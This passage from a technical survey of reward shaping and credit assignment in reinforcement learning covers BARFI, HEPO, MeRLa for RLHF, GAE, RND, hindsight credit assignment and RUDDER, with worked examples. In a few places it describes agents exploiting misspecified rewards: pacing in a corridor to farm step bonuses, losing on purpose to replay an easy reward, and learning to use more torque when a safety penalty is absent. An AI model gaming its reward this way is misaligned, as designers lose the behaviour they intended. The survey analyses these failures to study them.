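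The largest test used the HalfCheetah robot, with forward movement as the task reward and a torque penalty as the auxiliary reward. All the methods learned with the usual penalty, but only BARFI and a variant that needs more computation made progress when the penalty was four times as large. In this test, BARFI learned only a constant and one weight, with a fixed discount factor. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each task, and the experiments took 15 to 16 years of processor time in total.

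### How potential-based shaping did harm

The last column of the table looks like evidence against the shaping theorem, but in three of its four rows the theorem does not apply. The hints in those rows depend on the action, while the theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state. Gupta and colleagues used the bonus

γ f(s′,a′) − f(s,a)

These bonuses still cancel along a path, but they leave −f(s,a), which now differs between actions. In CartPole with the good hint, the controller's action loses 5 and the other action gains 1. The hint therefore pushes the agent away from the action it was meant to recommend. The bad hint reverses the two signs, which explains the perfect score. An agent could avoid the problem by adding f(s,a) back when it compares actions.

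The speed hint depends only on the state, so with a potential of zero at the end of the episode it leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent still scored 0.00. This may be because the potential acts as a baseline for REINFORCE, and a bad baseline makes the updates noisier. Suppose an agent chooses at random between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns nothing. A potential of 0.5 removes all the variance from the update, whereas a potential of 3 makes the variance 25 times as large as with no potential. Gupta and colleagues point out that the optimal value function, which is often recommended as a potential, can be too high in this way for an agent that still plays badly.

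The comparison did not include an agent trained only on MountainCar's task reward. That reward is rare, so the score of 0.00 may be partly due to the potential failing to help rather than doing harm.

### A constraint in place of a learned weight

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, also report that methods which preserve the best policy often do worse than training on the hint alone. Their own method, HEPO, trains two policies on shared experience. One policy, π_H, maximises only the hint's return H. The other maximises

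J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

In practice, HEPO multiplies the task reward by 1 + α. It raises α when the main policy earns less task reward than π_H and lowers it when the main policy earns more. This requires adjusting only one number, without differentiating through the learning process.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of which involve manipulating objects with two hands. They report that it made better use of the benchmarks' carefully designed rewards than PPO did. They also asked non-experts to design rewards. PPO often failed with these, while HEPO could match the performance achieved with expert rewards.

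HEPO's constraint is weak when the policy trained on the hint earns little task reward. In the short corridor from the section on shaping, a bonus for each step forward made endless pacing worth more than walking to the goal. The policy trained on the hint paces and earns no task reward, so a main policy that also paces satisfies the constraint. An earlier method, EIPO, compares the main policy with one trained on the task reward alone. This comparison would rule out pacing if the policy trained on the task reward can find the goal.

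### Shaping the reward in training from human feedback

Language-model developers face a related problem when they train on human preferences. A reward model, fitted to people's choices between answers, scores each finished answer. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) presents MeRLa, which adds a learned term to that score with a fixed strength of 0.3. MeRLa trains the term on 64 auxiliary tasks so that the combined score ranks preferred answers above rejected ones, then freezes it before training the language model. Unlike BiPaRS and BARFI, MeRLa never adjusts the term according to how well the trained policy performs.

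Chu tested MeRLa on LLaMA-3-8B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. The AlpacaEval gain was smaller with stronger reward models. It was 4.2 points with a model that scores individual reasoning steps and 3.5 points with an ensemble of five. These results are averages over three runs on a single base model. None of the tests used a deliberately harmful auxiliary reward.

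Chu presents the added term as approximately potential-based and therefore as leaving the best policy unchanged. But when the token-level bonuses are summed, the potential of the finished answer remains, and it depends on which answer the policy chooses. If the bonus were the same for every answer to a prompt, GRPO's comparison would cancel it and it would have no effect. The improvement therefore probably comes from changing which answers score best, not from learning the original objective faster.

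Other recent methods optimise the outer level without gradients. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) scores each token by its estimated contribution to the reward model's output, then uses Bayesian optimisation to choose how to weight the scores. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects shaping parameters by a validation score instead of the training return, to help the policy generalise better.

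### When the task reward is wrong

All of these methods correct an auxiliary reward against a standard they treat as correct, so they cannot correct errors in that standard. For BiPaRS and BARFI, the standard is the task reward. BARFI can reduce the task reward's weight in the inner training, but it still evaluates the result by the task return. Chu's guarantees likewise assume that the underlying reward model is uncorrupted.

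If the task reward is wrong, the outer level may even remove an auxiliary reward that would have helped. Suppose the task reward in the corridor with the key mistakenly gives 0.1 for every move to the right, and the designer adds a penalty for turning back. Pacing back and forth earns the most task reward, so the outer level learns to weaken or reverse the penalty.

This conflict arises in the robot tests. The torque hint came from earlier work that used it as a safety constraint, but Hu and colleagues judged their agents only by the standard task rewards. On Hopper and Walker2d, their methods learned to use more torque, which counted as a success in the experiment. It would be a failure for a designer who needed the torque limit but had left it out of the task reward.

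## How a bonus is credited to earlier actions

If the agent in the corridor gets a bonus for picking up the key, it should also learn to value the two moves that took it to the key. The learning algorithm determines what share of the bonus those moves receive, and that share can matter as much as the size of the bonus.

A method that learns its bonus must determine which earlier actions a bonus strengthens and, when a task reward arrives, which of the bonus's parameters to change. These two credit-assignment problems are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. PGRD's agent chooses actions by planning ahead, so a bonus does not strengthen its past actions. PGRD uses earlier steps only to work out which bonus parameters helped to earn a task reward. LIRPG's agent has no planner, so LIRPG uses earlier steps for both purposes.

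### How far back a trace reaches

An eligibility trace is the simplest way to credit a reward to earlier actions. The trace shrinks by a factor of β at every step, so an action taken k steps before a reward gets a weight of βᵏ. With β = 0.9, an action taken 5 steps before the reward gets a weight of 0.59, and one taken 50 steps before gets 0.005. With β = 0.99, the weights are 0.95 and 0.61.

A short trace biases the gradient because it leaves out the delayed effects of actions, and more experience does not remove this bias. A long trace includes those effects but makes the gradient noisier, since each reward also strengthens many actions that did not contribute to it. According to the scaling rules in the section on PGRD, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the bias to about a tenth and multiplies the variance by about 100.

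The best β depends on how long the effects of an action last. Baxter and colleagues measured the bias in a three-state world where the effects fade quickly. Even with β = 0, which credits only the latest action, the estimated gradient ended up within 7.7% of the true one and pointed in the same direction. In a second task, an agent pushed a puck towards a target by choosing a force ten times a second. A push that brings the puck closer now may make it overshoot later, and the researchers settled on β = 0.95, which spreads credit over roughly the last two seconds.

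In the earlier example, where PGRD learns a bonus for the key, the move towards the key and the pick-up each add about 4.2 to the trace. The agent then needs eight moves to reach the door. When the task reward arrives, the trace is about 7.8 if β = 0.99 and 3.5 if β = 0.9, but only 0.004 if β = 0.4, so in that case opening the door hardly changes the bonus. The PGRD experiments tried values of β from 0 to 0.99. Even with β = 0.99, an action would get less than 1% of the credit for a reward that came 500 steps later.

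LIRPG has no separate trace, but its discounted sums have the same effect. A bonus at step i has weight γ^(i−t) in the return of an earlier action at step t, and a task reward at step k has weight γ^(k−t). The task reward changes the bonus through the actions that precede both, so the two weights multiply. For an action 5 steps before the bonus and 50 steps before the task reward, the product is 0.58 with γ = 0.99 and 0.003 with γ = 0.9. LIRPG can also raise a bonus that comes after the task reward, because that bonus would also strengthen the action that earned the reward.

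### Generalised advantage estimation

With a good critic, an agent can learn from delayed rewards without a long trace, because the critic's estimate rises as soon as the agent makes progress. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined a critic with a trace in a formula that many actor-critic agents, including PPO, now use. It starts from the critic's error at each step,

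δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is positive when a step turns out better than the critic expected. The estimated advantage of an action is a decaying sum of this error and the later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here λ is a decay rate between 0 and 1, unrelated to the weight λ in LIRPG. Only the immediate error counts when λ = 0, while at λ = 1 the critic's later estimates cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(sₜ).

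Suppose an episode has five steps, with a bonus of 0.5 at step 3, a task reward of 1 at step 5 and γ = 1. The agent's first action leads to this episode half the time and otherwise to one with no rewards, and later actions make no difference. An untrained critic gives every state a value of zero. In the rewarded episode, an accurate critic gives the first state a value of 0.75, the next two 1.5 and the last two 1.

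| Action | Untrained critic, λ = 0 | Untrained critic, λ = 0.9 | Untrained critic, λ = 1 | Accurate critic, any λ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

With the untrained critic and λ = 0.9, the first action gets 0.41 from the bonus and 0.66 from the task reward. The bonus adds nothing to actions 4 and 5, which came after it. With the accurate critic, all the credit goes to the first action, the only one that mattered, and λ makes no difference.

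Real critics fall somewhere in between. A λ below 1 biases the gradient only to the extent that the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues point out that a γ below 1 biases it even with a perfect critic if the designer cares about the undiscounted total. This probably explains why the best λ in their experiments was lower than the best γ. A simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99, while λ = 0 caused too much bias. With γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96, the sum reaches about 22 steps ahead, or 0.2 seconds of simulated movement, and the critic has to account for anything later.

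The error δₜ is also the reward after potential-based shaping, with the critic's estimate as the potential. Schulman and colleagues use this to explain why the short sum can work. If the potential is the true value function, an action's whole effect on the expected return appears in the shaped reward for that step, and later shaped rewards add only noise. The agent therefore loses less by leaving out those later rewards when the critic is more accurate.

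### A separate value estimate for the bonus

So far the bonus and the task reward have shared one critic and one discount factor, which may not suit both. A task reward may be hundreds of steps away, but it stays the same throughout training. A novelty bonus is often available within a few steps, but it shrinks as the agent revisits the same states, so a shared critic has to keep adjusting as the sum of the two rewards changes.

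Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, therefore gave their agent two value estimates, computed by two output layers, or heads, of one network. Their method, RND, pays a bonus for observations unlike those the agent has seen before. Returns are sums of rewards, so the agent can estimate the two parts separately and add them:

V = V_E + V_I

V_E estimates the task return, and V_I estimates the bonus return. Each return can have its own discount factor and its own rule for handling the end of an episode.

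In RND, the task return stops at the end of the game, but the bonus return continues into the next one. Suppose an agent can stay somewhere safe and expect bonuses worth 10, or attempt a jump to new rooms worth 30 that fails 70% of the time and ends the game. If bonus returns stop at the end of the game, the jump is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the agent stays put. If they continue and the agent can expect bonuses worth 5 after restarting, the jump is worth 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 12.5, so the agent jumps. The real setback from losing is having to replay familiar parts of the game, and a bonus return that continues reflects this. Letting the task return continue would be risky, because the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat.

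Burda and colleagues tested these choices on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and 24 rooms on its first level. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms and scored higher when the bonus's returns continued from one game into the next. When the task reward was added, agents still found more rooms with continuing returns, but their average score was about the same.

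When both returns stopped at the end of the game, an agent with one value head did slightly better than an agent with two, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They kept two heads because a single head cannot use different discount factors or different end-of-episode rules for the two returns.

Changing the discount factors had a larger effect. Scores improved greatly when the task reward's discount factor was raised from 0.99 to 0.999 and the bonus's discount factor stayed at 0.99. Raising both to 0.999 gave worse scores than raising only the task reward's, although the higher factor had not harmed agents trained on the bonus alone. The size of these effects is uncertain, since each result was an average of five runs. Ten new runs of the best setting gave noticeably different scores, perhaps partly because the code had changed.

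### Learned weights between actions and rewards

Separate discount factors let the agent treat two kinds of reward differently, but within each kind the weight still depends only on elapsed time. Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*, replaced the fixed decay with a learned weight for each pair of action and reward. A network with parameters η computes

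wₜᵢ = f_η(sₜ, sᵢ₊₁, i + 1 − t)

from the state in which the agent acted, the state it entered when the reward arrived, and the time between them. The weight lies between 0 and 1. The researchers used it in two estimators. PWR weights the rewards themselves and subtracts a critic's estimate of the weighted sum, while PWTD weights the critic's errors:

PWR: Âₜ = Σᵢ≥ₜ wₜᵢ rᵢ − v(sₜ)

PWTD: Âₜ = Σᵢ≥ₜ wₜᵢ δᵢ

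Setting wₜᵢ to (γλ)^(i−t) in PWTD gives generalised advantage estimation.

Their motivating example is a person who takes an umbrella to work on a cloudy morning, experiences many unrelated rewards during the day and needs the umbrella on the way home. If each of T − 1 unrelated rewards has variance σ², they add (T − 1)σ² to the variance of the ordinary estimate. With 99 such rewards and σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10, so detecting an umbrella's benefit of 1 takes many episodes. Giving the unrelated rewards a weight of zero removes the noise without biasing the estimate. But a wrong weight can hide a real effect, so the weights need a reliable source.

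The algorithm learns the weights by meta-gradient, as LIRPG learns its bonus. It evaluates each updated policy on a new episode, which avoids LIRPG's importance-sampling correction. To save experience, it also uses that episode for the next policy update. Like LIRPG, it ignores the effect of the weights on earlier updates, which biases the gradient.

The main test was a key-to-door task with 15 steps to find the key, 90 steps of collecting apples and a reward of 10 at the door. The researchers changed the average value of the apples and how much it varied, and ran each version ten times. PWR learned faster than every other method except one with weights set by hand. PWTD learned more slowly and performed about as well overall as the existing methods. The learned weights gave actions in the key room credit for the reward at the door, but little for the apples in between. In the apple phase,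 they gave actions more credit for rewards that came sooner.

A comparison with an earlier method, RGM, suggests why the weights should depend on both the earlier step and the later reward. RGM learns one weight for each reward and applies it to all earlier actions. It did fairly well at the door but poorly overall. The reward for an apple should be credited to the step that led to it and not to picking up the key, but a single weight credits both equally.

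The gains were less consistent elsewhere. In bsuite, a set of small diagnostic tasks, PWR reduced total regret (the reward lost compared with the best behaviour) from 3,554 to 161 on a task about choosing between rewards with different delays. On two versions of the umbrella problem, neither estimator improved on the ordinary actor-critic agent by more than 3%. PWTD beat that agent on 30 of 49 Atari games, did worse on 14 and tied on five. PWR could not be used on Atari because training splits long games into segments, and an ordinary critic cannot estimate the missing part of a pairwise-weighted return. All these tests applied the weights to task rewards, so they did not measure how well the method would credit a learned bonus.

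### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, derive the weight from probabilities instead of adjusting it to improve the return. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and let hₖ(a|s,y) be the probability that it took a, given that it was in state y k steps later. By Bayes' rule,

hₖ(a|s,y) / π(a|s) = P(y after k steps | s, a) / P(y after k steps | s)

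The ratio is above 1 if the action made the later state more likely, below 1 if it made it less likely and exactly 1 if it made no difference. The advantage is then

A(s,a) = r(s,a) − r̄(s) + E[ Σₖ≥₁ γᵏ (hₖ(a|s,sₖ)/π(a|s) − 1) rₖ ]

where r̄(s) is the average immediate reward in s and E is an average over episodes that start from s and follow the policy.

In the corridor, an agent standing on the key picks it up half the time. Every agent that reaches the door with the key must have picked it up, so the hindsight probability of the pick-up is 1 and the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Half of all episodes end this way, with a discounted reward of 0.92, so the pick-up has an advantage of 0.5 × 0.92 × (2 − 1) = 0.46. Walking past has a ratio of 0 and an advantage of −0.46. Both advantages match the exact values from the start of the report. A successful episode contributes to both, whereas REINFORCE uses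 it only for the action the agent took.

The agent can learn h by supervised learning, training a network to predict the action taken in an earlier state from that state and a later one. This is often easier than predicting future states, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. But h depends on the policy, so the agent has to keep relearning it as its behaviour changes.

Another version conditions on the total return Z instead of a later state:

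A(s,a) = E[ (1 − π(a|s)/h(a|s,Z)) Z ], averaged over episodes that begin with a

The formula needs no critic, but it requires every action to have some chance of producing every possible return. The corridor does not meet this condition because an agent that walks past the key always gets a return of zero. The formula still gives the correct value of 0.46 for picking up the key, but it gives 0 for walking past it, when the correct value is −0.46.

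Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on three small tasks and averaged 100 runs. In a chain of states with a shortcut to the goal, the version that uses later states learned to take the shortcut faster than an ordinary actor-critic agent, and its advantage was larger when the agent rarely tried the shortcut. This version was also the least affected by noise in a task where only the first choice mattered and noisy rewards followed. The version that uses returns did no better than the ordinary agent in that task, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise. The third task was a one-step choice between two noisy rewards. When the agent could not see which state it had reached, later states gave it no useful information, and only the version that uses returns improved on the ordinary agent. Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems to future research.

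### Later work on the hindsight ratio

Estimating h is part of the difficulty. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines how an agent can learn h from limited data and how to combine the method with a value baseline. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) develops a more stable way to estimate the ratio for policy-gradient agents.

Another problem is that the credit can be noisy even if h is exact. Suppose the agent passes an apple on its way to the door and always eats it. The state in which it eats the apple includes whether it holds the key. If the agent picks up the key in half the episodes, the ratio for the pick-up is 2 in those episodes and 0 in the others, so the apple counts for the pick-up in half the episodes and against it in the rest. These effects cancel on average, but they bring back the noise that the method should have removed.

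*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with COCOA, which measures how much an action contributed to obtaining the reward rather than to reaching the state. The agent gets the apple with or without the key, so the ratio is 1 and the apple adds no credit for picking up the key. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) removes such noise by letting the critic, which provides the baseline, use information about later events. To keep the gradient unbiased, that information must not reveal which action the agent chose. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) notes that both methods need a learned model to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

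*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which proposes a competing method, checks COCOA against five properties that credit should have. It finds that COCOA gives no credit to actions without a causal effect, but may also give no credit to some actions that do have an effect. The credits also do not add up to the episode's return, so they cannot be used directly as redistributed rewards.

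Researchers have recently applied hindsight credit assignment to language-model agents, which have too many possible actions for a simple classifier. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows the model the outcome and has it reassess its earlier actions. According to the paper, small models may do this imprecisely, and a prompt containing the outcome differs from anything the agent sees while acting. *GraphHCA* (2026) replaces this extra pass through the model with a closed-form estimate.

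Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives an example in which no estimate from recorded text can work. A hidden coin toss determines the agent's action, and every recorded episode earns a reward of 1. The action could raise the expected reward by ½ or lower it by ½, and the records would be the same. Harutyunyan and colleagues rule this out in their formulas by assuming that, once the state is known, nothing else influences both the agent's choice and what follows. An agent that browses the web or runs software often sees only part of the state, so its text history may not satisfy that assumption.

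## Moving a delayed reward back to the actions that caused it

Redistribution moves a delayed reward to the actions that caused it, whereas the estimators in the previous section leave the reward where it arrives and change how much credit earlier actions get for it. If the agent in the corridor received its reward for picking up the key and nothing at the door, even a learner that looked only one step ahead would learn to take the key. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows when moving the reward leaves the best policy unchanged and which redistribution makes learning easiest.

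### What delay does to value estimates

Agents usually estimate action values in one of two ways, and delay causes a different problem for each. Temporal-difference methods, such as Q-learning, move each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the estimate for the next step. Monte Carlo methods average the returns that followed an action.

In temporal-difference learning, news of a reward travels back one step per episode. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and only the last step earns a reward r. With a step size α, the estimate for an action i steps before the last one first changes i episodes later, and only by

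αⁱ⁺¹ r

With α = 0.1 and i = 10, the first change is a hundred-billionth of the reward. The estimate stays biased towards its starting value for many more updates. Eligibility traces carry the reward back within a single episode, but its weight shrinks to (γλ)ᵏ after k steps.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay. But their theorem gives only the size of the first update, and later updates are larger. If every episode follows the same path, an estimate ten steps before the reward gets halfway to its true value in a little over 100 episodes, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the delay. Exponential growth is more plausible when episodes take many different paths, because the agent then rarely returns to the states through which information about the reward has to pass.

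Monte Carlo estimates avoid this bias but pick up noise from everything that happens later. Without discounting, the variance of the return after action a in state s is

V(s,a) = Var[r] + Var[q(s′,a′)] + E[V(s′,a′)]

The first two terms are the noise this step adds, and the third is the average noise from all later steps. A noisy reward at the end of an episode therefore affects the estimate for every state that can lead to it. If each state has three possible predecessors, the noise reaches up to 3 states one step earlier, 9 two steps earlier and 27 three steps earlier. This exponential growth slows once the noise has reached most of the states.

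### The redistribution that removes the delay

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. A redistribution that preserves the total reward of every episode meets this condition, so it also preserves the ranking of policies, including which is best. This result assumes that episodes end and rewards are not discounted.

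This guarantee holds wherever the reward goes, even if all of it moves to an irrelevant step. The position affects how fast the agent learns. A redistribution is optimal, in the paper's terms, if the expected sum of all later rewards is zero after every action, so that no action has a delayed effect on the expected reward. For a task that pays its whole reward at the end, this is the case exactly when the average reward for each step is the difference between consecutive action values:

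E[Rₜ₊₁ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ] = q(sₜ,aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

Here q is the action value under the current policy and the original, delayed reward. *RREDCoT* (2026) starts from the same condition to redistribute reward within a language model's reasoning.

Take an episode of five steps that ends with a return of 1, in a task where the return is always 0 or 1. Suppose the action values along the way, which here are the chances of success, are 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. With the value before the first step set to zero, the redistributed rewards are

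0.2, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.2

The rewards add up to 1. The second action gets the largest share because it raised the chance of success from 20% to 80%. The next two actions get 0 because they didn't change that chance. One in five episodes that begin with the same four steps ends in failure, with a last reward of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The expected last reward is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the expected total reward after the second step is also 0.

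The action value already includes all the reward the agent can expect, so it changes only when something happens that was not certain in advance. In the corridor, suppose an agent always walks to the key and picks it up half the time. Without discounting, the move onto the key's cell has a value of 0.5, picking up the key has a value of 1 and walking past it has a value of 0. Picking up the key therefore gets an immediate reward of +0.5 and walking past it gets −0.5, which are the advantages of the two actions. The remaining moves to the door get no reward.

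Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, in general, an optimal redistribution makes an action's average immediate reward equal to its original value minus an amount that depends only on the state. The agent can therefore compare actions in the same state by averaging their immediate rewards and ignoring later ones. If the redistribution puts the reward on the wrong step, the best policy stays the same, but this comparison fails. The agent then has to learn from whole returns again or estimate the remaining future reward separately.

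### Predicting the return with an LSTM

Nobody knows the action values beforehand, so RUDDER estimates their differences with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose memory cells can hold information over many steps. The LSTM reads an episode in order and, after each step t, predicts the final return, ĝₜ. Because it trains on finished episodes, whose returns are known, the task is ordinary regression. RUDDER gives the agent the change in the prediction, ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁, as its reward for step t.

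These changes add up to the last prediction, which may differ from the actual return. RUDDER makes up the difference with a correction after the final step:

correction = actual return − last prediction

If the last prediction in the example were 0.9 instead of 1.0, the rewards would be 0.2, 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.1, followed by a correction of 0.1. The total would still be 1.

A network without memory could also predict the return from each state, but it would make a new estimate every time. Suppose the true expectation stays at 0.8 for three steps and the network outputs 0.75, 0.85 and 0.80. The differences between these predictions give the agent false rewards of +0.10 and −0.05 for actions that changed nothing. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same until the network stores something new, so consecutive predictions share much of their error, and the shared error cancels when one is subtracted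 from the other. The agent solved one of the artificial tasks described below while the LSTM's predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a value function.

The Markov property causes a problem that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. The state at the corridor's door includes whether the agent holds the key, so the network can predict the return perfectly from that last state without using the pick-up. Its prediction may then change only at the door, in which case the redistributed reward arrives as late as the original.

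To address this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the full states. The part of the state that records the key changes only once, when the agent picks up the key. At the door, the latest difference contains no information about the key, so the network must remember the pick-up to predict the return, and its prediction can rise as soon as the pick-up happens. The theory assumes that the differences at separate steps are statistically independent, so that none of them reveals an earlier one. Few real tasks fully satisfy this assumption. The Atari version also gives the network the current screen, which can reveal what happened before.

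### Three artificial tasks and 52 Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of other methods, and ran 100 trials of each:

- **A time bomb.** The agent moves on a 31 × 31 grid and earns a large reward at the end, half the time, if it has visited the bomb. Every step towards the bomb costs a little and every step away earns a little. A temporal-difference learner has to carry the large reward a long way back before it outweighs the small ones.
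- **A choice between two branches.** Only the first action matters. The agent then moves at random through a tree, and each state it visits adds to a reward that arrives at the end. The later additions hide the effect of the first choice from a Monte Carlo learner.
- **Trace-Back.** The agent has to move up and then right, which costs 50 immediately and earns 150 at the end of the episode. Any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. This task tests potential-based shaping.

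The researchers counted the episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return. RUDDER needed significantly fewer than every alternative at every delay, and its advantage over temporal-difference methods appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. In Trace-Back with episodes of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes on average, compared with about 36,000 for the fastest variant of shaping and about 187,000 for Q-learning with eligibility traces. All three tasks are small enough for a table of action values, and each has the kind of delay RUDDER was designed to handle.

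The Atari experiments compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 titles. Each agent trained for 200 million frames with three random seeds, and both used the same settings, tuned for plain PPO. RUDDER had the higher average score over the last ten games of training on 29 titles and plain PPO on 23, although in three of these the difference rounds to zero. RUDDER also scored higher over the whole of training on 32 titles.

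The paper highlights four games in which high scores depend on a delayed reward:

| Game | PPO, last ten games | RUDDER, last ten games | PPO, all of training | RUDDER, all of training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 | 61.5 | 179 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 | 1,393 | 1,918 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | 738 | 885 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | 1,105 | 2,462 |

In Bowling, points arrive only at the end of a turn, which can last more than 200 frames. RUDDER moved those points to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Seaquest, it rewarded the player's submarine for surfacing to refill its oxygen. The final scores overstate RUDDER's advantage in Solaris, because plain PPO got worse late in training. Over the whole of training, the advantage was 38%.

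The losses were sometimes large too. In Gopher, RUDDER's final score was 23,367 and PPO's was 102,916. In Hero, RUDDER scored less than half as much as PPO. Arjona-Medina and colleagues traced most failures to the LSTM, which learned slowly in Breakout, produced false rewards in Hero, fitted only the first levels of Qbert and suffered from explaining away in Double Dunk. In Montezuma's Revenge neither agent scored, so there was no reward to redistribute. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards come quickly, since training the LSTM takes extra time, and that an LSTM has trouble with very long sequences. The results for individual games are also uncertain because there were only three seeds.

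### Fitting step rewards by least squares

A simpler approach drops the memory and assumes that the return is a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. A network R̂_θ(s,a) predicts the reward for each step, and training adjusts it until the predictions add up to the observed return. This is least-squares return decomposition, which Efroni, Merlis and Mannor analysed in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2021). For an episode τ of T steps with return R(τ), the loss is

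L = E[ ( R(τ) − Σₜ R̂_θ(sₜ,aₜ) )² ]

Each episode supplies only one number for T unknown rewards, so many solutions can fit equally well. Suppose every recorded episode in the corridor is either the shortest successful run or one in which the agent walks past the key. The network can fit every return exactly by assigning 1 to the pick-up. It can also assign 1 to entering the door's cell with the key, which leaves the reward as late as before. A third solution assigns 1/9 each to the pick-up and the eight moves after it.

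Uniform redistribution avoids fitting a model. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-Space Smoothing*, reward each state-action pair with the average return of the episodes that contain it:

R̂(s,a) = E[ R(τ) | (s,a) occurs in τ ]

An action that occurs mostly in good episodes gets a high reward. In the corridor, with an agent that picks up the key half the time, the pick-up gets 1, walking past gets 0 and the two moves towards the key get 0.5 each. These rewards correctly rank picking up the key above walking past it, but every later move with the key gets as much reward as the pick-up. The rewards also do not preserve the total. Even if each is divided by 11, the number of steps in a successful run, a successful run earns 0.91 instead of 1 and a failed run earns 0.09 instead of 0.

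Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, combined the two ideas. The least-squares loss requires the network to process every step of an episode before it can make a single update, which is slow when episodes are long. Their method draws a random subset I of K steps and scales up the sum of its rewards to estimate the total:

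L_K = E[ ( R(τ) − (T/K) Σₜ∈I R̂_θ(sₜ,aₜ) )² ]

The estimate is right on average, but its random error adds to the loss. Ren and colleagues show that

L_K = L + E[ T² · Var(R̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K−1)/(T−1)) ]

where Var(R̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within an episode. For example, take ten steps, a return of 1 and K = 5. If one step holds the whole reward, the subset includes that step half the time, so the estimate is either 2 or 0 and the squared error is always 1. If every step holds 0.1, the estimate is always 1 and the error is zero.

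Using a random subset therefore penalizes uneven rewards. With K = T the penalty vanishes and the method is ordinary least squares. With K = 1 the penalty is strongest, and for episodes of equal length the best solution is uniform redistribution divided by T. The default of K = 64 in episodes of 1,000 steps reduces the penalty's weight to about 1.5% of that maximum.

Among the three exact solutions for the corridor, the penalty favours the one that spreads the reward over nine actions, because the variance of its rewards within a successful episode is 45 times smaller than in the other two. Under this solution, the agent receives its first reward at the pick-up. The penalty moves some of the reward to earlier actions because a more even spread has lower variance, not because it identifies the pick-up as the cause.

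### Results on robots with one reward per episode

Ren and colleagues tested these methods on simulated MuJoCo robots. They withheld the usual reward for each step and gave the agent only the total at the end of each episode, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. They trained the agent with SAC, an actor-critic method that reuses stored experience. They used the same settings for all robots and averaged each result over 30 runs.

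Randomised decomposition generally learned faster and reached better final policies than uniform redistribution, RUDDER and LIRPG (the meta-gradient method that learns a bonus). Ren and colleagues attribute LIRPG's slower learning to its need for fresh experience from the current policy. They say RUDDER has the same need and must also make a difficult long-range prediction.

They also tested a version that subtracts an estimate of the variance penalty, so that it optimises the plain least-squares loss with equally little computation. This version did worse on most robots, so the penalty seems to help learning as well as reduce computation. When they compared subset sizes from 1 to 128, larger subsets generally did better, but only HalfCheetah, whose episodes are the longest on average because they never end early, clearly benefited from subsets larger than 64.

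This benchmark suits additive models because the withheld reward was a sum of rewards for individual steps, mainly for moving forward, so there is a per-step reward function for the network to recover. In the corridor, the original reward is also a function of the current state and action, but the agent receives it at the door, so even a perfect reconstruction would leave the same delay. The MuJoCo results show that these methods can recover immediate rewards from their total, which is different from tracing a late outcome to an early decision.

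### What later methods change

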